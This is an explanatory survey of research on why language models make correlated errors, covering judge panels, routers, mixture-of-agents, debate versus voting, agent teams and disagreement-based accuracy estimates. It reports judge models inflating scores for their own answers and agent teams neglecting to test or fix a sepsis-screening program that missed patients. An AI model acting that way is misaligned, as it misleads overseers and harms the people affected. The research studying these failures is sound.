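$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

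where D is the set of questions. Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n the number of options. Independent models that spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options would agree with probability

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

The similarity score is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models actually reach:

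$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always fully confident. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they agree on 75% instead, their similarity is 0.28.

### More capable models err more alike

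Goel and colleagues applied this score to 130 models on two collections of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that distillation or further training within one company could not explain the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. In their regression for HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share a wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer adds only 2.2 points.

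*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tests common sense with questions in which an obvious detail can mislead, seems to show the opposite. It reports that failures overlapped most among the weaker of its twelve models, while the most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, resembled the others least. But it measures overlap by dividing the number of questions that both models failed by the number that at least one failed, which doesn't adjust for accuracy. Two models that fail independently would score 0.43 if each failed 60% of questions, but 0.05 if each failed 10%.

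Language models' errors also overlap on questions that aren't multiple choice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from other studies with different questions.

Shared errors make models less reliable at checking each other, because a judge model with no answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher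 marks, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a different model to rank the same applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable.

### Why would separate models share mistakes?

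Some questions are harder than others, which makes errors overlap even if the models have nothing else in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the earlier results this explains. They reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards with a model from educational testing, in which the probability that model j handles item i correctly is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

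Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ sets how easy the item is, aᵢ sets how much ability matters, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so dᵢ also captures how tempting a wrong option is. Including dᵢ removed most of the remaining correlation between models and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

However, the program estimates d from the same models' answers, so a blind spot shared by every model looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated. Their similarity appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models to the data. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

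The remedy for a shared mistake depends on whether it comes from a blind spot or a hard question. A model trained differently might not share the blind spot, but it would probably still struggle with a question that is hard for all models.

Tempting wrong options account for part of the overlap in models' mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models that answer questions about images. When two models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the answers across questions lowered this to 26–27%, so a general tendency to pick certain answer letters can't explain the agreement. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such a tendency among 24 models, but it depended on a single small model.

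A common developer or architecture seems to matter less than one might expect. Goel and colleagues found that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be enough to make errors more varied. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

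$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared false acceptances rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Part of the overlap comes from the first term, which depends only on how often each model errs. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models are paired matters far more than whether they come from different families.

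Faulty answer keys can make good models appear to share mistakes, because two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) introduces a way to find suspicious test items and reports that 81% of those it flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. New benchmarks often copy such errors from older ones.

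Wrong answer keys can create a false link between capability and similarity. Suppose 3% of the keys for a four-option test are wrong, and two models err independently. If each knows 60% of the answers, they agree on 36% of the questions that both appear to get wrong, close to the 33% expected by chance. If each knows 95%, they agree on 89%, because on most of those questions both models are right and the key is wrong. Goel and colleagues' similarity score would rise from 0.02 in the first case to 0.35 in the second. The effect is limited in their study because they chose tests on which the models still made many real errors, but it becomes more serious as models improve. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of 103 image models, found that 42–48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

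Shared training data is another plausible cause, but the studies above don't isolate its effect. Goel and colleagues note that researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable in order to show what causes the similarity.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli measured how this overlap affects a panel of nine judges from seven model families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, plus 1,000 from RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses.

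To predict how independent judges would perform, Kohli recorded how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. A simulation drew each judge's vote independently at those rates. The table compares these predictions with the actual results. "Better aggregation" is the higher of two methods' scores. One method weights judges by their known accuracy, and the other estimates their error patterns from the votes alone.

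| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Better aggregation | 72.2% | 77.7% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. Better aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual and predicted accuracy. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

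On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such joint failures would be less than one. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label, so the judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 items where they were unanimous. Independent judges would have been right on about 99.98% of their unanimous verdicts.

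Different wording, a different order of labels and more random sampling barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made it slightly worse, with 1.94 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy. Removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from two companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Chen likewise found only slightly higher correlations within model families than between them.

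### Are these really mistakes?

The "correct" label on these items is often only the most popular one. At least 80% of people agreed on 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that divided people most, and 22 had no label that even half of the people chose. On average, about 35% of people gave the same answer as the panel. Many of these shared failures are therefore closer to disputed readings than to plain errors, and the panel gave a defensible answer more than 72.0% of the time.

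Ambiguous items also make errors correlate. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels independently from the human answers to each item. These panels had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, because people are more often in the minority on ambiguous items. The nine models had only about half as many. On the 179 items where people largely agreed, the models had 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguity can't be the main cause of their correlated errors.

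Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% when the items are divided more finely. Jo and colleagues find that difficulty explains most of the correlation between models, but they define difficulty differently. Kohli measures it by how much people disagree, while Jo and colleagues infer it from which questions the models get wrong. If a question is easy for people but misleads most models, Kohli's definition treats it as a shared mistake, while Jo and colleagues' treats it as a hard question.

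### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Questions with a documented legal answer leave less room for such disputes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't report how often this would happen by chance, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%.

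A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, well above the average model (74.6%) but below the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4%. If the models had the same accuracies but made independent errors, a majority vote would be right on about 98%, so correlated errors explain most of the gap between 84.3% and 98%. The vote also did worse than the best model partly because the weakest models had as many votes as the strongest.

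Models can fail on the same question for several reasons. Among the hardest questions, two concerned a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one concerned a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. On two others, the correct option was "both" or "none", and every model chose a more specific option. Another question contained a misprint, giving a penalty as "thirty percent (10%)". The models' answers grouped by ability more than by company, and Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's. But this grouping also counts shared right answers, so strong models would look alike even if their mistakes were unrelated.

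### Choosing models that fail differently

If company names are a poor guide to which models make different mistakes, a designer can test every candidate on labelled questions, but labels may be scarce. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) proposes a measure that needs only the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts.

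It uses file compression. A compressor saves space by predicting each character from those before it, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and xy the two texts joined. Their distance is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, the distance is 0.6. If compressing them together saved nothing, the total would be 900 bytes and the distance would be 1. The answers' length and choice of characters also affect the distance, so Tieman and Markou repeat the calculation with each answer's bytes in random order and subtract the distance expected from the shuffled versions. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, although it describes only the outputs, not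 how the networks work inside.

One study measured the diversity between pairs of 38 models, using repeated answers to 100 prompts, and compared it with the wrong answers each pair shared on ten benchmarks. More diverse pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after allowing for accuracy and differences in the meaning of their text. The average rank correlation was modest, at −0.22, and shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when stronger models were used to measure the differences in meaning. Differences in meaning alone predicted shared errors weakly or not at all.

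Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models by diversity. They compared the 200 highest-scoring groups with groups whose members were about as accurate. A group answered only if at least three members agreed.

| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Matched groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No answer | 16.1 | 15.7 |

Selection thus removed about one wrong answer in ten and added slightly less than one correct answer per 100 questions. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on every benchmark and more correct ones on nine of the ten. On the tenth, a set of very difficult expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. They left 5.5 more unanswered because members that disagree more often are less likely to form a majority, whether right or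 wrong. When a group needed four matching answers instead of three, any reduction in wrong answers from diversity came only from answering less often.

The diverse groups still did worse than their best members. Even when the most common answer won without a majority, the groups got 78.1% of questions right. The best member of each group, chosen by its accuracy on a separate half of the questions, got 84.7%.

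## Do votes, panels and debates among language models give better answers?

A vote uses only the models' final answers and ignores how each model reached its answer, which model is strongest in which subject, and how a model might change its answer after reading another's. Researchers have built procedures that use this information, and most of these procedures beat a single model in their first tests. But they run models many times per question, so a fairer test would compare them with the best single model given the same amount of computation.

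### Asking one model several times

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, the simplest way to use extra computation on one model. A program asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common final answer. The model's reasoning varies between attempts because it picks its tokens partly at random. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites an original gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

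More attempts help only if the right answer is the model's most common one. Repeated sampling therefore removes occasional mistakes but not consistent ones, which is the main reason to use other models as well.

### Panels of judges

In a judge panel, several models grade the same work and a program combines their grades. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed a panel of three small models from different companies to replace GPT-4, then the usual judge. On factual questions, each judge marked an answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, and the majority decided. The table shows agreement with human graders on three datasets. The scores are corrected for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

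| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 at less than a seventh of the cost. Part of the gap came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions to 0.725. The panel's lead over its best member was at most 0.014, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. But the panel was first or second on all three datasets, and no single judge was best on all of them.

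A mixed panel also reduces the effect of judges favouring their own answers. In one test by Verga and colleagues, each model that also served as a judge inflated its own score more than any other judge did. On HotpotQA, the panel's scoring errors varied less across the models being scored than any single judge's, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

*RoPoLL* (2026) treats faulty judges like the Byzantine participants in federated learning and proves that, under its fault model, they can bias a standard panel without limit. On a 1-to-5 scale, one bad judge out of three can shift the average by up to 1.33 points.

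### Sending each question to one model

A router uses information about the question to choose which model answers it. Developers first run every candidate model on a set of training questions and record which answers are right. A simple router then finds the training questions most similar to a new one and picks the model that did best on them. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) lists other designs, including classifiers that predict each model's chance of being right. Only the chosen model has to answer, so routing takes much less computation than a vote.

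*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. In one part, five routers chose among twenty small models of about 7 billion parameters each. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores.

| Choice of model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 48.8 |
| Worst of the five routers | 61.3 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
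| Best of the five routers | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 |
| Perfect choice for each question | 91.6 |

The best router gained 3.9 points over the best single model, about a sixth of the possible gain. It did slightly worse than using the best model for each dataset, so it may have learned little more than to distinguish mathematics from programming. Routers did badly when few models had the right answer. On the 11.9% of questions that at most three of the twenty models got right, two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time.

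With larger commercial models, several recent routers, including the OpenRouter service, failed to beat the best single model. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that, ignoring cost, no router it tested beat the best single model on questions unlike those the router was trained on.

### Writing a new answer from several drafts

Mixture-of-agents uses the models' full answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version in which six models each write a draft. Each model then receives all six drafts, with a warning that some may be wrong, and writes a new one. An aggregator model then combines the new drafts into a single answer, and can take a fact from one and an explanation from another. The method also suits tasks such as writing a letter, where a vote is useless because no two answers are identical.

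Wang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a system's responses to 805 instructions with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. After a correction for length, six open-weight models together won 65.1% of comparisons, compared with 51.3% for the best of the six alone and 57.5% for GPT-4o. The aggregator also did better when it wrote a new answer than when it picked one of the drafts.

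Results conflict on whether the variety of models helps or just the number of drafts. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) took a shorter version of the method and replaced the six models' drafts with six from the strongest model, WizardLM, which raised the score from 59.1% to 65.7%. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite, with 61.3% for six different models and 56.7% for six drafts from one model, Qwen1.5-110B. However, they also reported 63.8% with WizardLM writing the drafts.

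Li, Lin and colleagues then combined three small models that specialise in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures, always with six drafts and the general-knowledge model as aggregator.

| Method | Knowledge | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six drafts from the specialist | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
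| The same, with the specialist as aggregator | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

In programming and mathematics, even the best mixture of models did worse than a single answer from the model specialised in that subject. This comparison favours the specialists because it assumes that someone already knows which model suits each task. On a test that mixed the three subjects, two mixtures beat repeated drafts from one model, but by less than half a point. Across more than 200 experiments, final answers improved with both the quality and diversity of the drafts, but quality mattered more.

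### Does debate add anything to a vote?

In a debate, models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. After one or more rounds, a vote usually decides the final answer. In an early study, Yilun Du and colleagues found that debate helps most when the first answers are wrong in different ways. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* points out that this and other early studies did not compare debate with methods that use the same amount of computation.

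Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates among five copies of one small model with a plain vote on their first answers. The vote takes less computation, because a debate also starts with five answers and then continues. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine versions of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
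| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. On arithmetic, the vote among Qwen models was right 99% of the time. In debates where every model read all the others' answers, accuracy was 76% after two rounds and 67% after five.

Choi and colleagues explain this by treating each model's belief as a tally of points for each possible answer. A model answers at random in proportion to its tally, then adds one point for every answer it sees, including its own. Suppose each of N models has a points for the right answer and b for wrong ones, so its chance of being right is p = a/(a+b). On average, Np of the answers it sees are right, so its expected chance in the next round is

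$$\frac{a + Np}{a + b + N} = \frac{p(a+b) + Np}{a+b+N} = p$$

With three models, a = 3 and b = 2, the chance of a correct answer starts at 0.6. It rises to 0.75 if all three answer correctly and falls to 0.375 if all three are wrong, but its average over all possible outcomes stays at 0.6. The calculation includes only the models' answers, not their arguments, so it leaves out the main reason debate might work. Still, the models' measured average accuracy hardly changed from round to round.

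If models kept every correct answer once they had given it, the Qwen average would rise to about 83%, but this requires knowing which answers are correct. A practical substitute, in which a model keeps its answer if that answer matches the majority, reached about 76%, still just below the plain vote.

Tests that use equal amounts of computation give similar results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debating for three rounds beat one model by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The advantage disappeared against a vote over nine samples from one model, which beat debate by 2.3 points on one benchmark. During debate, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange, and voting over independent samples improved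 accuracy at least as much for the same computation.

Part of debate's apparent benefit comes from giving models a second attempt. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that, on a set of hard questions, models that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's did as well as or better than debating copies of the same model. Reading other models' answers also uses computation that a model could spend on reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared self-consistency with debate at 980 settings with equal token budgets. Self-consistency matched or beat debate at 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead at only 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the budget was large.

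Debate may suit some kinds of question better than others. When Choi and colleagues gave the models different roles, such as doctor or psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%. With other roles on school mathematics, the vote scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways of ending a debate and found that voting worked better on reasoning tasks, while requiring agreement worked better on knowledge tasks.

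### Sixty-seven models

Chen counted how often all the models were wrong at once, because this joint failure rate limits how much any method that selects one of their answers can gain. The ranges in the last column show the uncertainty from the small counts.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
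| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | up to 3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

The best of the 67 models solved 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems alone. Picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have added 11.2 percentage points, leaving the 5.2% of problems that every model failed. A Gaussian copula fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicts that all the models would fail together on 2.1% of problems. The actual rate was about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 3.4. Fitting every pair of models separately raises the prediction only to 2.3%. In random subsets of the models, the gap between the predicted and actual rates grew with the size of the subset, as Chen's proof about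 shared causes of failure predicts.

The gap depends heavily on which correlation is used. The copula requires the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which Chen estimates at 0.78. Mistakenly using the correlation between their right-or-wrong records, which is only 0.53, would make the actual rate look 32 times as high as predicted. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

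Chen tested routers only on a separate mix of easier benchmarks with 15 models, where the best model scored 92.3% and a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7%. The best of four routers captured 9% of the available gain, and its uncertainty range included zero. Two others did worse than the best single model. The fourth, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, sent every question to the best model. In *LLMRouterBench*, the best router captured about a sixth of the available gain, perhaps because the small models tested there had more distinct specialities.

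Chen found that majority voting among unequal models lowered accuracy. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, the vote scored on average ten percentage points below the group's best member on a hard benchmark and two points below on the easier mix.

Diversity did help when the models were closer in ability. Chen used six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% to compare a vote among three different models with a vote over three samples from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples. The vote among different models was more accurate in all 60 random splits of the data, by between 1.0 and 5.0 percentage points and by 2.7 on average. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. These results fit those of Li, Lin and colleagues,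 in which mixing models usually failed because it brought in weaker ones.

### The same questions without the options

Both science rows in the table use the same question set, GPQA-Diamond. When Chen removed the answer options and asked for free responses, the joint failure rate rose from near zero to 12.7%. The two runs used different numbers of models, but average accuracy among the 11 models in both fell from 66% to 51%.

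Guessing explains at least part of the difference. If 18 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would be wrong only 0.6% of the time. A joint failure rate near zero on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't mean that at least one model knows the answer to each question. A perfect router would often pick a lucky guess, which no real router could learn to do. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* raises the related problem that a model that succeeds where the best one fails might fail if asked again.

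The exact rate for free responses is uncertain because five language models judged them by majority vote. Every model would be wrong on 19 of the 79 questions if a correct answer needed the approval of all five judges, and on three if it needed the approval of only one.

### Teams that divide the work

In a vote, every model attempts the whole task, so the others can make up for one model's mistake. Language models also work as agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Teams of agents often divide a task, so if one agent does its part badly, no other agent has done the same part.

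Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 35 to 36 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a model's gap on one task doesn't predict its gap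 on another.

The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Programmers concentrated on their own parts, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it once they noticed. On average across the models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 3.9 points and was no longer significant. The evidence was weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

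Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

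Coordination is harder still when agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinator serve everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The separate agents could message each other, but with Claude Opus 5 they achieved only 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

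In another setting, agents placed a shared food order or booking, and one user had a specific request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent completing the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it checked out before the message reached its context. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5% succeeded without any change. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference (47.4%).

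Messaging can also lower agents' success rate. In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents with shared patient notes booked urgent patients successfully 69.5% of the time when they could message each other and 81.0% when they couldn't. A coordinator had the advantage of seeing every request in one place and succeeded 84.3% of the time, but the separate agents' success rate rose to 95.3% after Paliskara and colleagues told them to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller.

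## What can disagreement between networks reveal?

If two networks give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Detecting disagreement doesn't require labels, so it can serve as a warning once a system is in use and nobody knows the right answers. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case in which researchers had already accepted a wrong translation and discovered the error when a second model, which they were trying out to save money, gave a different result. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since two networks can make the same mistake.

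### Estimating an error rate without labels

Two networks that each err on 10% of inputs could disagree on no inputs if their errors are identical, or on as many as 20% if their errors never coincide. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two training runs of the same network disagree about as often as each one errs. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images and different starting weights, the average error rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When the two networks trained on separate images, the error rate was 34.1% and the disagreement was 35.4%.

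The rate at which two training runs disagree can match the error rate of a single run because large groups of runs tend to be calibrated. If 80% of runs classify an image as a cat and 20% as a dog, two runs chosen at random disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the group is calibrated, 80% of all such images show cats and the rest show dogs. A random run is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. For any share q of runs that choose cat, both rates are 2q(1−q).

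The estimate fails when the group is overconfident. If only 60% of those images show cats, the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, but the runs still disagree on only 32%. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) points out that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an error estimate matters most. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was meant to do without. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in a different style from those they were trained on. For pretrained networks, error and disagreement stayed close in most combinations of styles, but not when the networks learned from photographs and then classified sketches or cartoons.

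### Agreement-on-the-line

Drawing the line that relates accuracy on shifted data to accuracy on familiar data takes labelled examples of the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

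where A is either accuracy or agreement, and Φ⁻¹ is the normal-curve function used in randomised smoothing. We can therefore fit a and b to agreement rates and use them to predict accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement rates give a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A network with 90% accuracy on familiar data should then have about 81.4% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 80.6%.

The table compares the two lines for five shifts. R² measures how closely the points follow a line, with 1 for a perfect fit.

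| Shifted data | Slope, agreement | Slope, accuracy | R², agreement | R², accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.972 | 0.946 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images | 0.954 | 0.952 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.411 | 0.700 | 0.424 | 0.738 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.381 | 0.373 | 0.226 | 0.263 |

Where the relation holds, the predictions were off by at most two percentage points on average. It fails for the wildlife and tissue images, but this can be detected without labels because the agreement rates no longer follow a line. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. They match only for neural networks, whereas accuracy follows a line for many other kinds of model too.

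*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found the same pattern in fine-tuned pretrained models. The predictions were off by about 2% of the true value on CIFAR-10.1, but by 14–15% on ImageNet-C, even after the researchers excluded distortions for which agreement did not follow a line.

### Answering only when members agree

Disagreement can also help determine whether an ensemble should answer a particular question. If too few members agree, the ensemble can abstain or pass the question to a person. This usually lowers coverage, the share of questions the ensemble answers, but raises accuracy on those it does answer.

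Suppose five members answer two-option questions, and each is right 80% of the time. The table compares independent errors with the earlier example of shared failures, where a common cause makes every member wrong on 5% of questions and errors are otherwise independent.

| Members that must agree | Coverage, independent | Accuracy, independent | Coverage, shared failures | Accuracy, shared failures |
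|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 94.2% | 100% | 92.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 74.4% | 99.1% | 83.2% | 93.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 99.9% | 45.2% | 88.9% |

A unanimous answer is almost certainly right if the members' errors are independent, but when members share failures, unanimous answers are less accurate than ordinary majority answers. Requiring unanimity throws out many right answers because one member disagrees, but it keeps every shared failure, since all five members agree on those. Kohli's nine language-model judges had the same problem, and only 90.9% of their unanimous verdicts were right. With more than two options, members that fail together may choose different wrong answers, and their disagreement would then expose some of the failures.

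### Checking one language model against another

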